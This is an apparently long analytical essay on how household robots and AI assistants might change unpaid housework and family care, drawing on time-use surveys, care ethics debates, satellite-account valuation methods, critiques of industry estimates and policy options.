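Cleaning seems to offer less meaning. FlowingData's *Where We Find Meaning in the Everyday* ranked narrower categories from the American survey, and housework came near the bottom for meaning, with relaxing lower still. Someone who relaxes for an hour instead of cleaning will probably enjoy the change but not find the time any more meaningful.

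Some people get satisfaction from chores, and they would keep part of it if robots did the work. *What Type of Housework Happiness Do You Prefer?* surveyed about 1,250 people in Taiwan on what made them happy in housework. For 13 per cent it was easing their spouse's burden, and for 10 per cent it was feeling comfortable once the chores were done. A robot could provide both by doing the chores. It would be less useful to the 5 per cent who valued their family's thanks, or to the larger number who treated housework as a kind of leisure, though they could still do it themselves.

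### Which tasks people want robots to do

Ray, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Why Automate This?*, tested whether people most want to hand over the tasks that take the most time or the ones that feel worst. They combined three sources:

- In an online survey, 1,949 people each rated 50 tasks, from a list of about 2,000, by how much they wanted a robot to do them.
- The 2021 American Time Use Survey provided the average time people spend on each activity.
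- The 2021 well-being module provided average feelings during each activity.

The researchers grouped the tasks into the time-use survey's broader categories, so changing the sheets became part of interior cleaning. They then ranked the activities by each measure and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists are in the same order, −1 that they are in opposite orders, and 0 that there is no connection between them.

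| Compared with the desire for a robot | Rank correlation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 0.03 | No |
| Happiness | −0.36 | Yes |
| Pain | 0.30 | Yes |
| Stress | 0.22 | No |
| Meaning | −0.21 | No |

People most wanted robots to do cleaning tasks such as mopping floors and scrubbing bathroom fixtures. Among household activities, they least wanted help with preparing food and drink, the activity that takes the most time, but they wanted a robot to clean the kitchen afterwards. Omori and colleagues similarly found that most married people in Japan would turn down a cooking robot even at a low price. A forecast that adds up the hours machines could save will overstate the benefit if many of those hours are spent on cooking that people would rather do themselves.

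The link with happiness is weaker evidence than it seems. The full list of more than 50 activities included sports and other leisure, which fail the third-person test. People enjoy these and don't want a robot to do them. A correlation of −0.36 would not be statistically significant across the 20 household activities alone, so the result depends partly on the longer list. The lack of any link with time may also be due to the method, because the time figures are averages over everybody. A job that takes one person a whole Saturday once a year adds very little to the average, however much that person would like to avoid it.

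Results for separate groups need even more caution. Women were keener to automate stressful activities, and people on middle incomes were keener to automate activities they found less meaningful. The low- and high-income groups showed no significant pattern, but the high-income group had only about 40 people in the robot survey. Ray and colleagues calculated 42 of these correlations and found six that were significant, when about two would look significant by chance alone. Different people reported the feelings and the wishes, so the study can't show whether someone who hates ironing also wants a robot to do it.

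### What an average hides

Even an accurate average would be a poor guide to what people would lose by giving up part of an activity. Suppose a father looks after his daughter for four hours, and his happiness in successive hours is 5.6, 5.2, 4.4 and 3.2. His average is 4.6, about the same as for childcare in the 2006 survey and well above the 3.9 for television. The averages suggest that he would be less happy if a machine entertained his daughter for all four hours while he watched television. But he would probably be happier if it took over only the fourth hour, when his happiness was below the television average.

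Kahneman and Krueger warn that each extra hour of an activity is likely to be worth less than the one before. *What Does A Good Day Look Like?* found in the American diaries from 2013 and 2021 that socialising had one of the strongest links with having a better day than usual, but that time beyond two hours made no further difference. The same would apply to time freed from housework, so a fifth hour of television may be worth less than the average hour.

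Averages also combine very different kinds of care. *Child Care Time, Parents' Well-Being, and Gender* (Roeters and Gracia, 2016) found that parents experienced interactive childcare as more meaningful and less stressful than routine care. The ideal machine would therefore take over routine tasks such as washing and dressing, and leave parents the bedtime story. The AI experts in the 2023 forecast, however, expected nearly the opposite, that machines would save a larger share of the time parents spend teaching a child than of the time they spend on physical childcare. Software can already tell stories, but no robot now on sale can safely change a nappy.

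How meaningful people find care also depends on their situation. Carers aged 75 and over rated 82 per cent of their caring for adults as very meaningful, compared with 29 per cent among those aged 18 to 29. Many of the older carers were probably looking after a husband or wife. They were also more often very tired, so they might want help with lifting without wanting anyone to take their place.

### Can a machine give real care?

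Whatever carers feel about giving up the work, the people they look after may lose something. Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argue in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) that almost every care task involves older people's social and emotional needs, which robots can't meet. They think real care comes from someone who is concerned about the person and can understand something of what old age or illness is like. In their view, a woman who believes that a robot is fond of her is mistaken, and the people who gave it to her have encouraged the mistake. They therefore think it unethical to replace human company with an imitation, even if it cheers her up.

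How much weight this deserves depends partly on what makes a life go well. If only feelings count, a comforting illusion does no harm unless it breaks down. If it also matters that our relationships are real, the woman has lost something even if she never finds out. Most people seem to care whether their relationships are real, since few would be happy to learn that a friend had been paid to like them.

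However, a robot need not deceive anyone. Many people can enjoy talking to a machine while knowing what it is, as they enjoy a character in a novel. The objection is stronger for people with dementia, who may not be able to keep in mind that the robot is a machine. The switched-off seal in the Australian trial gave residents about as much pleasure as the working one, and it involves less pretence.

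The argument also applies much less to machines that do physical work. A man lifted by a hoist doesn't expect it to care about him. His daughter can still care about him while the hoist does the lifting, and she may find it easier to talk to him if her back doesn't hurt.

Sparrow and Sparrow reply that much human contact happens during practical tasks. Suppose a son visits his mother every Saturday and cleans her flat for two hours. If a robot did the cleaning, he could spend that time talking to her, or he could stop coming every week. Staff in Japanese nursing homes with more robots did concentrate more on tasks that needed a human touch, but they were on shift whether or not a machine did the lifting, whereas a relative with a job and children may spend the freed time elsewhere.

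### What caring does for the carer

In *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that the debate over care robots had neglected carers. She holds that looking after someone can develop moral qualities such as empathy, and teaches people how to give help and accept it in turn. Because people acquire these qualities through practice, they might become less able to respond to one another's needs if machines took over care. Vallor thinks robots could also support carers who would otherwise be too exhausted to care well.

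People plausibly learn patience by looking after a difficult parent, but some become resentful instead. The well-being surveys can't test whether caring improves character, because they measure how carers feel, not how they treat others. It is also unclear how much care a person has to do to benefit morally. If most of the benefit comes from the first few hours a week, a carer who does forty hours could hand over thirty without losing much of it. If caring does improve character, men have more to gain than women from doing more of it, because they now do less than their share.

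Care can also tire people in ways that extra free time may not fix. Musick (2024) found that American mothers were more tired than fathers during time with their children, and that differences in sleep, leisure, type of activity and solo parenting didn't explain the gap. This may be because mothers feel more responsible even when both parents are in the room, a feeling that a robot doing the laundry wouldn't change.

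Expectations also affect how meaningful care feels. GOLTC's *The paradox of caregiving* describes a Japanese study in which women who met social expectations by providing a lot of care reported more satisfaction and meaning. The pattern was almost the reverse for men, who were happier when they worked long hours in paid jobs. The women may have found real purpose in caring, but they may also have been relieved to escape criticism, or have made the best of a role they couldn't refuse. It is hard to distinguish these explanations with a survey, so a high score for meaning doesn't prove that someone chose to provide care.

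In *The Invisible Heart* (2001), the economist Nancy Folbre stresses that good care often depends on a personal tie, because a carer who is fond of someone notices more and tries harder. That is a reason to doubt that a machine, or even a stranger, can replace a relative hour for hour. But affection also puts the carer in a weak position, since a daughter who loves her father can't threaten to stop looking after him. A machine that could safely watch him for an evening would let her leave the house, though it might also give her brother an excuse never to help.

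The person giving care and the person receiving it can want different things. A father may feel ashamed when his daughter bathes him and prefer a machine, even though she values the closeness. His wishes should come first because it is his body, and her moral development is a poor reason to overrule them. In another family, the father might accept help only from his daughter, who is worn out. His preference is a good reason for her to do some of the care herself, but it doesn't oblige her to do all of it.

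### What older people say they want

Surveys suggest that many older people would welcome robots for some tasks but not others. Smarr and colleagues (2014) interviewed 21 Americans aged 65 to 93 who lived independently for *Domestic Robots for Older Adults*. The participants preferred a robot to a person for chores, handling objects and managing information, but wanted a person for personal care and leisure activities. The sample was small, and people who can still bathe themselves may feel differently when they need help every day.

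Japanese adults seem more open to machines in personal care. In a 2013 opinion survey by Japan's Cabinet Office, about two-thirds said they would like their carers to use robots. A common reason was that they wouldn't have to worry about imposing on the carer, which supports the idea that a machine can spare people embarrassment or guilt. But the question was about carers using robots, and someone who would like a nurse to use a lifting machine may not want a machine to replace the nurse.

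The European Commission's *Public Attitudes towards Robots* (2012) found much more resistance. Sixty per cent of people in the European Union thought robots should be banned from caring for children, older people and disabled people. The question combined these three groups and was put to adults of all ages, so the result doesn't show what older people want for themselves. All of these surveys also predate today's chatbots and home robots, and most respondents had never used a care robot. It would be more informative to ask the same people before and after a month with a machine they were free to return.

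### Would people be free to choose?

People who enjoy a household task can usually keep doing it. Those who like cooking can still cook, and a robot vacuum doesn't stop anyone from sweeping, although standards of cleanliness may rise and make sweeping by hand harder to keep up. People who want a human carer may not have as much choice.

Whoever pays for care often decides whether a person or a machine provides it. Suppose a local authority funds ten hours of home visits a week for an older woman, at $30 an hour, or $300 a week. A machine that costs $100 a week can do the tasks that fill six of those hours. If the authority pays for the machine and cuts her visits to four hours, it spends $220 and saves $80. To have a person for the other six hours, she would need to find $180 a week. People on low incomes would then get machine care by default, even if none of them had asked for it.

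Sparrow and Sparrow expected this kind of economic pressure to reduce human contact. Japanese nursing homes with more robots didn't have fewer staff, but a funder that wanted to cut spending might reduce staffing. The funder could protect people's choice by guaranteeing everyone a minimum number of visits, whether or not they accept a machine. But a fixed budget would then help fewer people, and someone on a waiting list might prefer a machine to nothing.

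Social norms could also narrow the choice by pushing people towards or away from a machine, whatever they or their parents wanted. If most families had a machine that watched an ageing parent, an employer might stop accepting a father's illness as a reason to go home early. In a community that expects daughters to provide care, a woman who bought the same machine might be criticised for neglecting her father.

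People with advanced dementia may be unable to say which tasks they would accept from a machine. They could record their preferences earlier, but these may change. Someone who rejected a robotic pet at 70 may hold one happily at 85, and someone who agreed to a lifting robot may later find it frightening. Somebody would then have to be there to watch how the person reacts and judge what they want.

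## Who would gain, and how can the gain be measured?

GDP leaves out unpaid housework, so when a family rents a robot to do its cleaning, GDP rises by the full price of the subscription. Similarly, GDP counts a whole restaurant bill, which covers the ingredients and the cook's time, but only the groceries when someone cooks at home. GDP would therefore include what households spend on automation but leave out most of what they get from it.

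GDP leaves out unpaid housework, so it overstated growth when American women moved into paid jobs. It rose by the value of their paid work, with no deduction for the housework they gave up. Osmonbekov (2026), in *$6 trillion a year in unpaid labor isn't counted in GDP*, reports that the economy grew by an average of 6.3 per cent a year from 1965 to 2020, or 6.1 per cent with household work included, before adjusting for inflation.

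### Household satellite accounts

Some governments publish household satellite accounts, which are statistics kept alongside GDP that put a money value on unpaid work. Statisticians calculate this value in two ways. The input method adds up what it would cost to do the work. The output method multiplies the number of meals, miles or loads of washing by what a business would charge for each, then subtracts the cost of ingredients and other supplies.

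The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates American GDP, uses the input method. Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, gives the full value of a household service as

value = WL + RK + PM

where L is hours of unpaid work, W the wage for such work, K the household's stock of durable equipment, R the yearly cost of using it, M the materials and P their price. Home cooking came to about $2.8 trillion in 2024 by this formula, and slightly more than half of that was food. Leaving out the materials gives value added, which is the figure to compare with GDP.

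| Value of unpaid work, 2024 | Total | Size relative to GDP |
|---|---|---|
| US, Government Accountability Office (GAO) | at least $5.6–6.0 trillion | 19–20% |
| US, Bureau of Economic Analysis | about $5.6 trillion | about 19% |
| UK, Office for National Statistics (ONS) | £1.5 trillion | 52% |

The first row comes from GAO's *Unpaid Household Work* (September 2026), and the last from ONS's *Household Satellite Account, UK* (November). The ONS figure for 2025, £1.6 trillion, is provisional.

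The two-and-a-half-fold gap between the British and American totals reflects differences in what they count. The American totals leave out secondary childcare, while the Office for National Statistics (ONS) treats children as being in unpaid care whenever they are not at school, nursery or another formal setting. The ONS also values unpaid travel at £458 billion, using miles travelled and the prices of private vehicles and taxis. It says it would still count a trip in a self-driving car as unpaid work because somebody has to supervise the car.

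Changes in method can also outweigh any effect of AI on the estimates. The Office for National Statistics had estimated a year earlier that unpaid work was worth 61 per cent of GDP in 2023. Its later estimate was 52 per cent, and much of the drop comes from a new rule about which goods count as supplies.

### What is an hour worth?

Statisticians who value unpaid work by the hour have to choose a wage. They can use replacement cost, which is what it would cost to hire somebody for the job, or opportunity cost, which is what the person doing the work could have earned instead. An hour of washing-up has the same value at replacement cost whether a lawyer or a shop assistant does it, but the lawyer's hour is worth several times as much at opportunity cost.

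The replacement cost of unpaid care depends on the wage assumed for the replacement worker. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *5 new insights into unpaid care* (2026) values unpaid care at A$461 billion using the wage for each type of task, but A$306 billion using the minimum wage. *Unseen Efforts* (2026) values unpaid care in the United States at $1 trillion a year, or more than $2.4 trillion with higher wages. It counts an hour of secondary care as half an hour of primary care, which is at least an attempt to include time on call.

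The choice of wage can decide whether a robot seems worthwhile. Suppose a household saves 5 hours a week, or 260 hours a year, with a robot that costs $499 a month, or $5,988 a year. Its gain is

gain = vH − P − Q

where v is the value of an hour, H the hours saved, P the price and Q the loss if the robot does the work less well. The table uses $20 an hour for a hired cleaner and $35 for what the person could earn. In the last row, somebody spends one of the five hours redoing the robot's work.

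| Per year | At $20 an hour | At $35 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Value of 5 hours a week | $5,200 | $9,100 |
| Gain after paying for the robot | −$788 | +$3,112 |
| Gain if one hour goes on redoing work | −$1,828 | +$1,292 |

The household breaks even when an hour is worth about $23. GDP rises by $5,988 in every case, as long as the household doesn't cut its other spending and an American company provides the whole service.

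For somebody who values free time at $35 an hour, the robot is better than doing the chores oneself, but it costs more than a cleaner at $20 an hour. If a good cleaner is available at that wage, this household would gain $3,900 by hiring one, $788 more than it gains from the robot.

If the person uses the 260 hours for paid work at $35 an hour, GDP rises by about $15,000 from the new earnings and the subscription. But if tax takes 30 per cent of the extra pay, the person keeps $6,370, which leaves only $382 after paying for the robot. If the person rests instead, GDP rises only by the price of the subscription. The household may still be much better off, because someone who hates cleaning could value avoiding an hour of it at more than an hour's pay.

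Satellite accounts don't capture this gain either. Under the input method, the value of the household's unpaid work falls by $5,200 when the robot takes over. Adding the $5,988 rise in GDP makes the whole economy $788 larger, although the same cleaning gets done. Under the output method, the cleaning is still worth $5,200, but the subscription now counts as a cost of producing it. Household value added therefore falls by $5,988, which cancels the rise in GDP. Neither method includes the value of the 260 free hours, because both measure unpaid work, not leisure.

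### PwC's $330 billion

The consultancy PwC has tried to put a value on the time that AI could save at home. PwC's *The $330 billion opportunity* (2026), published in July, estimates that AI assistants could bring American households up to $330 billion a year in time saved and costs avoided. PwC says that this is not an addition to GDP. Nearly half of the total comes from household chores, and the calculation for those runs roughly as follows:

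1. An average American spends 101 minutes a day on chores, or 614 hours a year.
2. AI saves 30 per cent of that, or 184 hours.
3. Only 27 per cent of the saved time counts as useful, which leaves 50 hours.
4. PwC values those hours at average wages, allows for avoided costs such as late fees, and multiplies by the number of people it expects to use AI in this way. It assumes 40 per cent will do so by 2031, up from 11 per cent today.

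The second step is the weakest. The savings come from Lehdonvirta and colleagues' survey of experts, which covered any kind of AI technology, including machines for manual tasks, but PwC's study covers software that produces plans, reminders and checklists. A good meal planner may save a few trips to the shops, but it won't cut the time spent cooking, cleaning and doing laundry by 30 per cent.

Another $74 billion comes from what PwC calls social coordination, which includes keeping in touch with family and "sustaining support networks". Much of this fails the third-person test, since nobody can pay someone else to keep up a friendship. Without chores and social coordination, about $91 billion remains.

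PwC's third step probably makes the total too low. The 27 per cent comes from a study of how clinicians would use time that technology freed up, and it leaves out most of the time people would spend resting. Counting every saved hour in full would raise the total to about $1.2 trillion. But the formula doesn't subtract what households pay for AI or the time they spend checking it. One carer told PwC's interviewers that "you should be checking everything it does".

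The tables are also inconsistent. Adding up the totals for each type of household gives $412 billion, not $330 billion. PwC explains that it varied the 27 per cent figure by household type, but the highest figure was 33.5 per cent, which could raise a total by at most a quarter. Shopping and errands come to $19 billion in one table and $45 billion in the other.

PwC calls the study "Meta-sponsored" on its web page *The $330 billion opportunity in household AI*. Meta makes AI assistants, so a large estimate of their value helps it with customers and lawmakers. Meta's sponsorship doesn't make the estimate wrong, and PwC deserves credit for publishing assumptions that others can check. But nearly three-quarters of the total depends on savings that this kind of software is unlikely to deliver, or on time that mostly isn't work.

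### What people would accept to give up AI

Another way to value AI is to ask people how much money they would want in return for losing it. This measures consumer surplus, the benefit people get from something beyond what they pay for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person was offered one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500.

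The share of users who accepted each price to give up AI gives a demand curve. By this estimate, half of users would give it up for about $11 a month. The mean was $124.50, because a minority wanted far more. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion in the newest survey, from July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The average value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the latest growth came from new users.

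Much of the total comes from answers at the top of the range. The published mean and median imply that nearly half of the $124.50 mean comes from the part of the curve above $200. If every user valued AI at the median, the March total would be only about $16 billion. The questions were also hypothetical, and people often name different sums when real money is at stake. But the curve stops at $500, an amount that 12 per cent of respondents refused, so the true mean could be higher.

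These figures don't show whether PwC is right about the home, because almost half of the people in the March survey used AI for work, and others may have valued it for fun or company. Adding the two estimates together would count some benefits twice, since people who would miss a chatbot's help with the family calendar have already included it in their price. The surplus estimate is the better guide to what AI is worth to its users today, because it is based on their choices rather than a forecast of time saved. It is still unknown how much of that value comes from unpaid work.

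### Who gains and who loses

A robot subscription of $5,988 a year is 3 per cent of a $200,000 income but 15 per cent of a $40,000 income. Chatbots cost much less, but richer and younger households have still been quicker to try them.

Counting unpaid work usually makes households look more equal. Revaluing Care's *The Shrinking Cushion of Unpaid Care* explains that economists tend to value every hour of it at a housekeeper's wage, and these values vary much less between households than earnings do. This equalizing effect has shrunk since the 1960s as unpaid work has become smaller relative to market income. Leeds University Business School's *When unpaid cooking, cleaning and child care get a dollar value* adds that single parents' earnings rose sharply, but their unpaid work fell so much that, counting both, they did not gain on married parents.

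A government that measured the benefit of robots by opportunity cost would reach the awkward conclusion that the robots should go to the highest earners. Saving five hours a week would be worth $20,800 a year to somebody who earns $80 an hour, but $3,900 to somebody who earns $15. The benefit would be the same for both if it were measured by replacement cost or simply in hours.

Paid domestic workers have the most to lose. The UN's International Labour Organization estimated in 2021 that there were 75.6 million of them worldwide. About three-quarters were women, and about four-fifths worked informally, usually without unemployment insurance. Suppose a cleaner has ten clients who each pay for three hours a week at $20 an hour. If three of them replace her with rented robots, her weekly income falls from $600 to $420. She may find other clients for jobs robots do badly, such as scrubbing a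 bathroom, but those are often the most tiring.

Care workers' jobs are safer for now, because employers struggle to find enough staff and no robot can do most of the work. Worse contracts may be a greater danger to them than job loss. In the Japanese nursing homes, the extra staff associated with robots were mostly non-regular workers.

Remote robot operators would gain jobs that cleaners lose. Suppose an operator abroad earns $6 an hour and needs two hours to do what a local cleaner did in one for $20. The operator gains $12 and the cleaner loses $20, leaving $8 for the robot company and its customers to share. The operator may be much poorer than the cleaner, so this isn't obviously a bad exchange. But it is hard to see who would enforce the operator's rights in a dispute. The operator's pay would count as an import, so that part of the customer's subscription would add nothing to American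 GDP.

Family carers could gain a lot because they provide so much care. *Family Caregivers Account for $1 Trillion in Essential Care*, by AARP, an American organisation for older people, estimates that 59 million carers provided 49.5 billion hours of care in 2024. Saving a tenth of that time would be worth about $100 billion a year at AARP's rate of $20.41 an hour. That rate has risen by 23 per cent since AARP's previous estimate, mainly because paid care became more expensive, so the same hour of care is now valued more highly.

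These calculations hardly count the people who receive care. If a machine saves a daughter five hours a week but leaves her father lonelier, every measure based on her time includes only the gain. His loss belongs in Q, and researchers can estimate it only by asking him or observing how he gets on.

### What governments could do

Governments could subsidise household robots, as Japan has done for care robots. This would help families who can't afford the $499 monthly subscription. Blank and colleagues also suggest training or subsidies for groups that have been slow to take up chatbots, such as older households. But paying half the robot subscription for a million households would cost about $3 billion a year, for machines that may soon be out of date. Subsidies might also lead manufacturers to keep prices higher. The case is stronger for lending families proven equipment, such as hoists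 and bed sensors, with somebody to install it and show them how to use it.

The money could go to care services instead. At $30 an hour, the price of one robot subscription would buy nearly four hours a week of a care worker's time. That is less than the five hours the robot saves, but a care worker can take charge of a person, so the family carer can leave the house. The National Partnership for Women & Families, an American advocacy group, argues that flexible work is no substitute for a trained home health aide, and calls for paid leave and more public spending on childcare and home care. The main objections are cost and staffing. A country that is already short of care workers can't hire many more without raising their pay, which would benefit the workers but make each hour of care more expensive.

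A carer's allowance pays relatives for work they already do, and lets them decide whether to spend it on a machine, a helper or the rent. Paying a proper rate would be expensive, since even $5 for each of AARP's 49.5 billion hours would cost almost $250 billion a year. An allowance may also encourage women to give up their jobs. The economist Nancy Folbre told Osmonbekov that valuing unpaid work shouldn't mean sending women back to the home, because the work is "very disempowering" however valuable it is. Eligibility rules can also discourage carers from using machines. If an allowance requires 35 hours of care a week, a carer whose new hoist cuts her hours from 38 to 33 will lose it. Basing the allowance on the needs of the person receiving care would avoid this.

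Shorter working hours would give time to people who will never own a robot, and might let fathers do more at home. But the earlier evidence from Japan and Korea suggests that most of the extra time wouldn't go to housework. Someone earning $20 an hour who works four fewer hours a week would lose $4,160 a year unless their employer raised hourly pay. Hospitals and nursing homes would have to hire more people to cover the same shifts.

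Without regular time-use surveys, a government can't tell whether the other policies save anyone time, although the surveys help nobody directly and the money could pay for care instead. The output method can't replace them. The ONS uses it to value laundry by the number of loads and the price of a wash, and neither would change if a robot did all the folding. Some countries are improving their data. The ONS has collected nine waves of time-use data since April 2020, Australia has paid its statistics bureau to estimate the hours and value of unpaid care, and the US National Academies' *A Data Infrastructure for Measuring the Care Economy* has examined how to fill the gaps in American data.

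The most useful questions to add to surveys would be whether a robot or an AI assistant did part of a task, how long somebody spent supervising it, and whether that person was free to leave. If statisticians wait until most homes have robots, they will have no record of how the same families spent their time before they got one.
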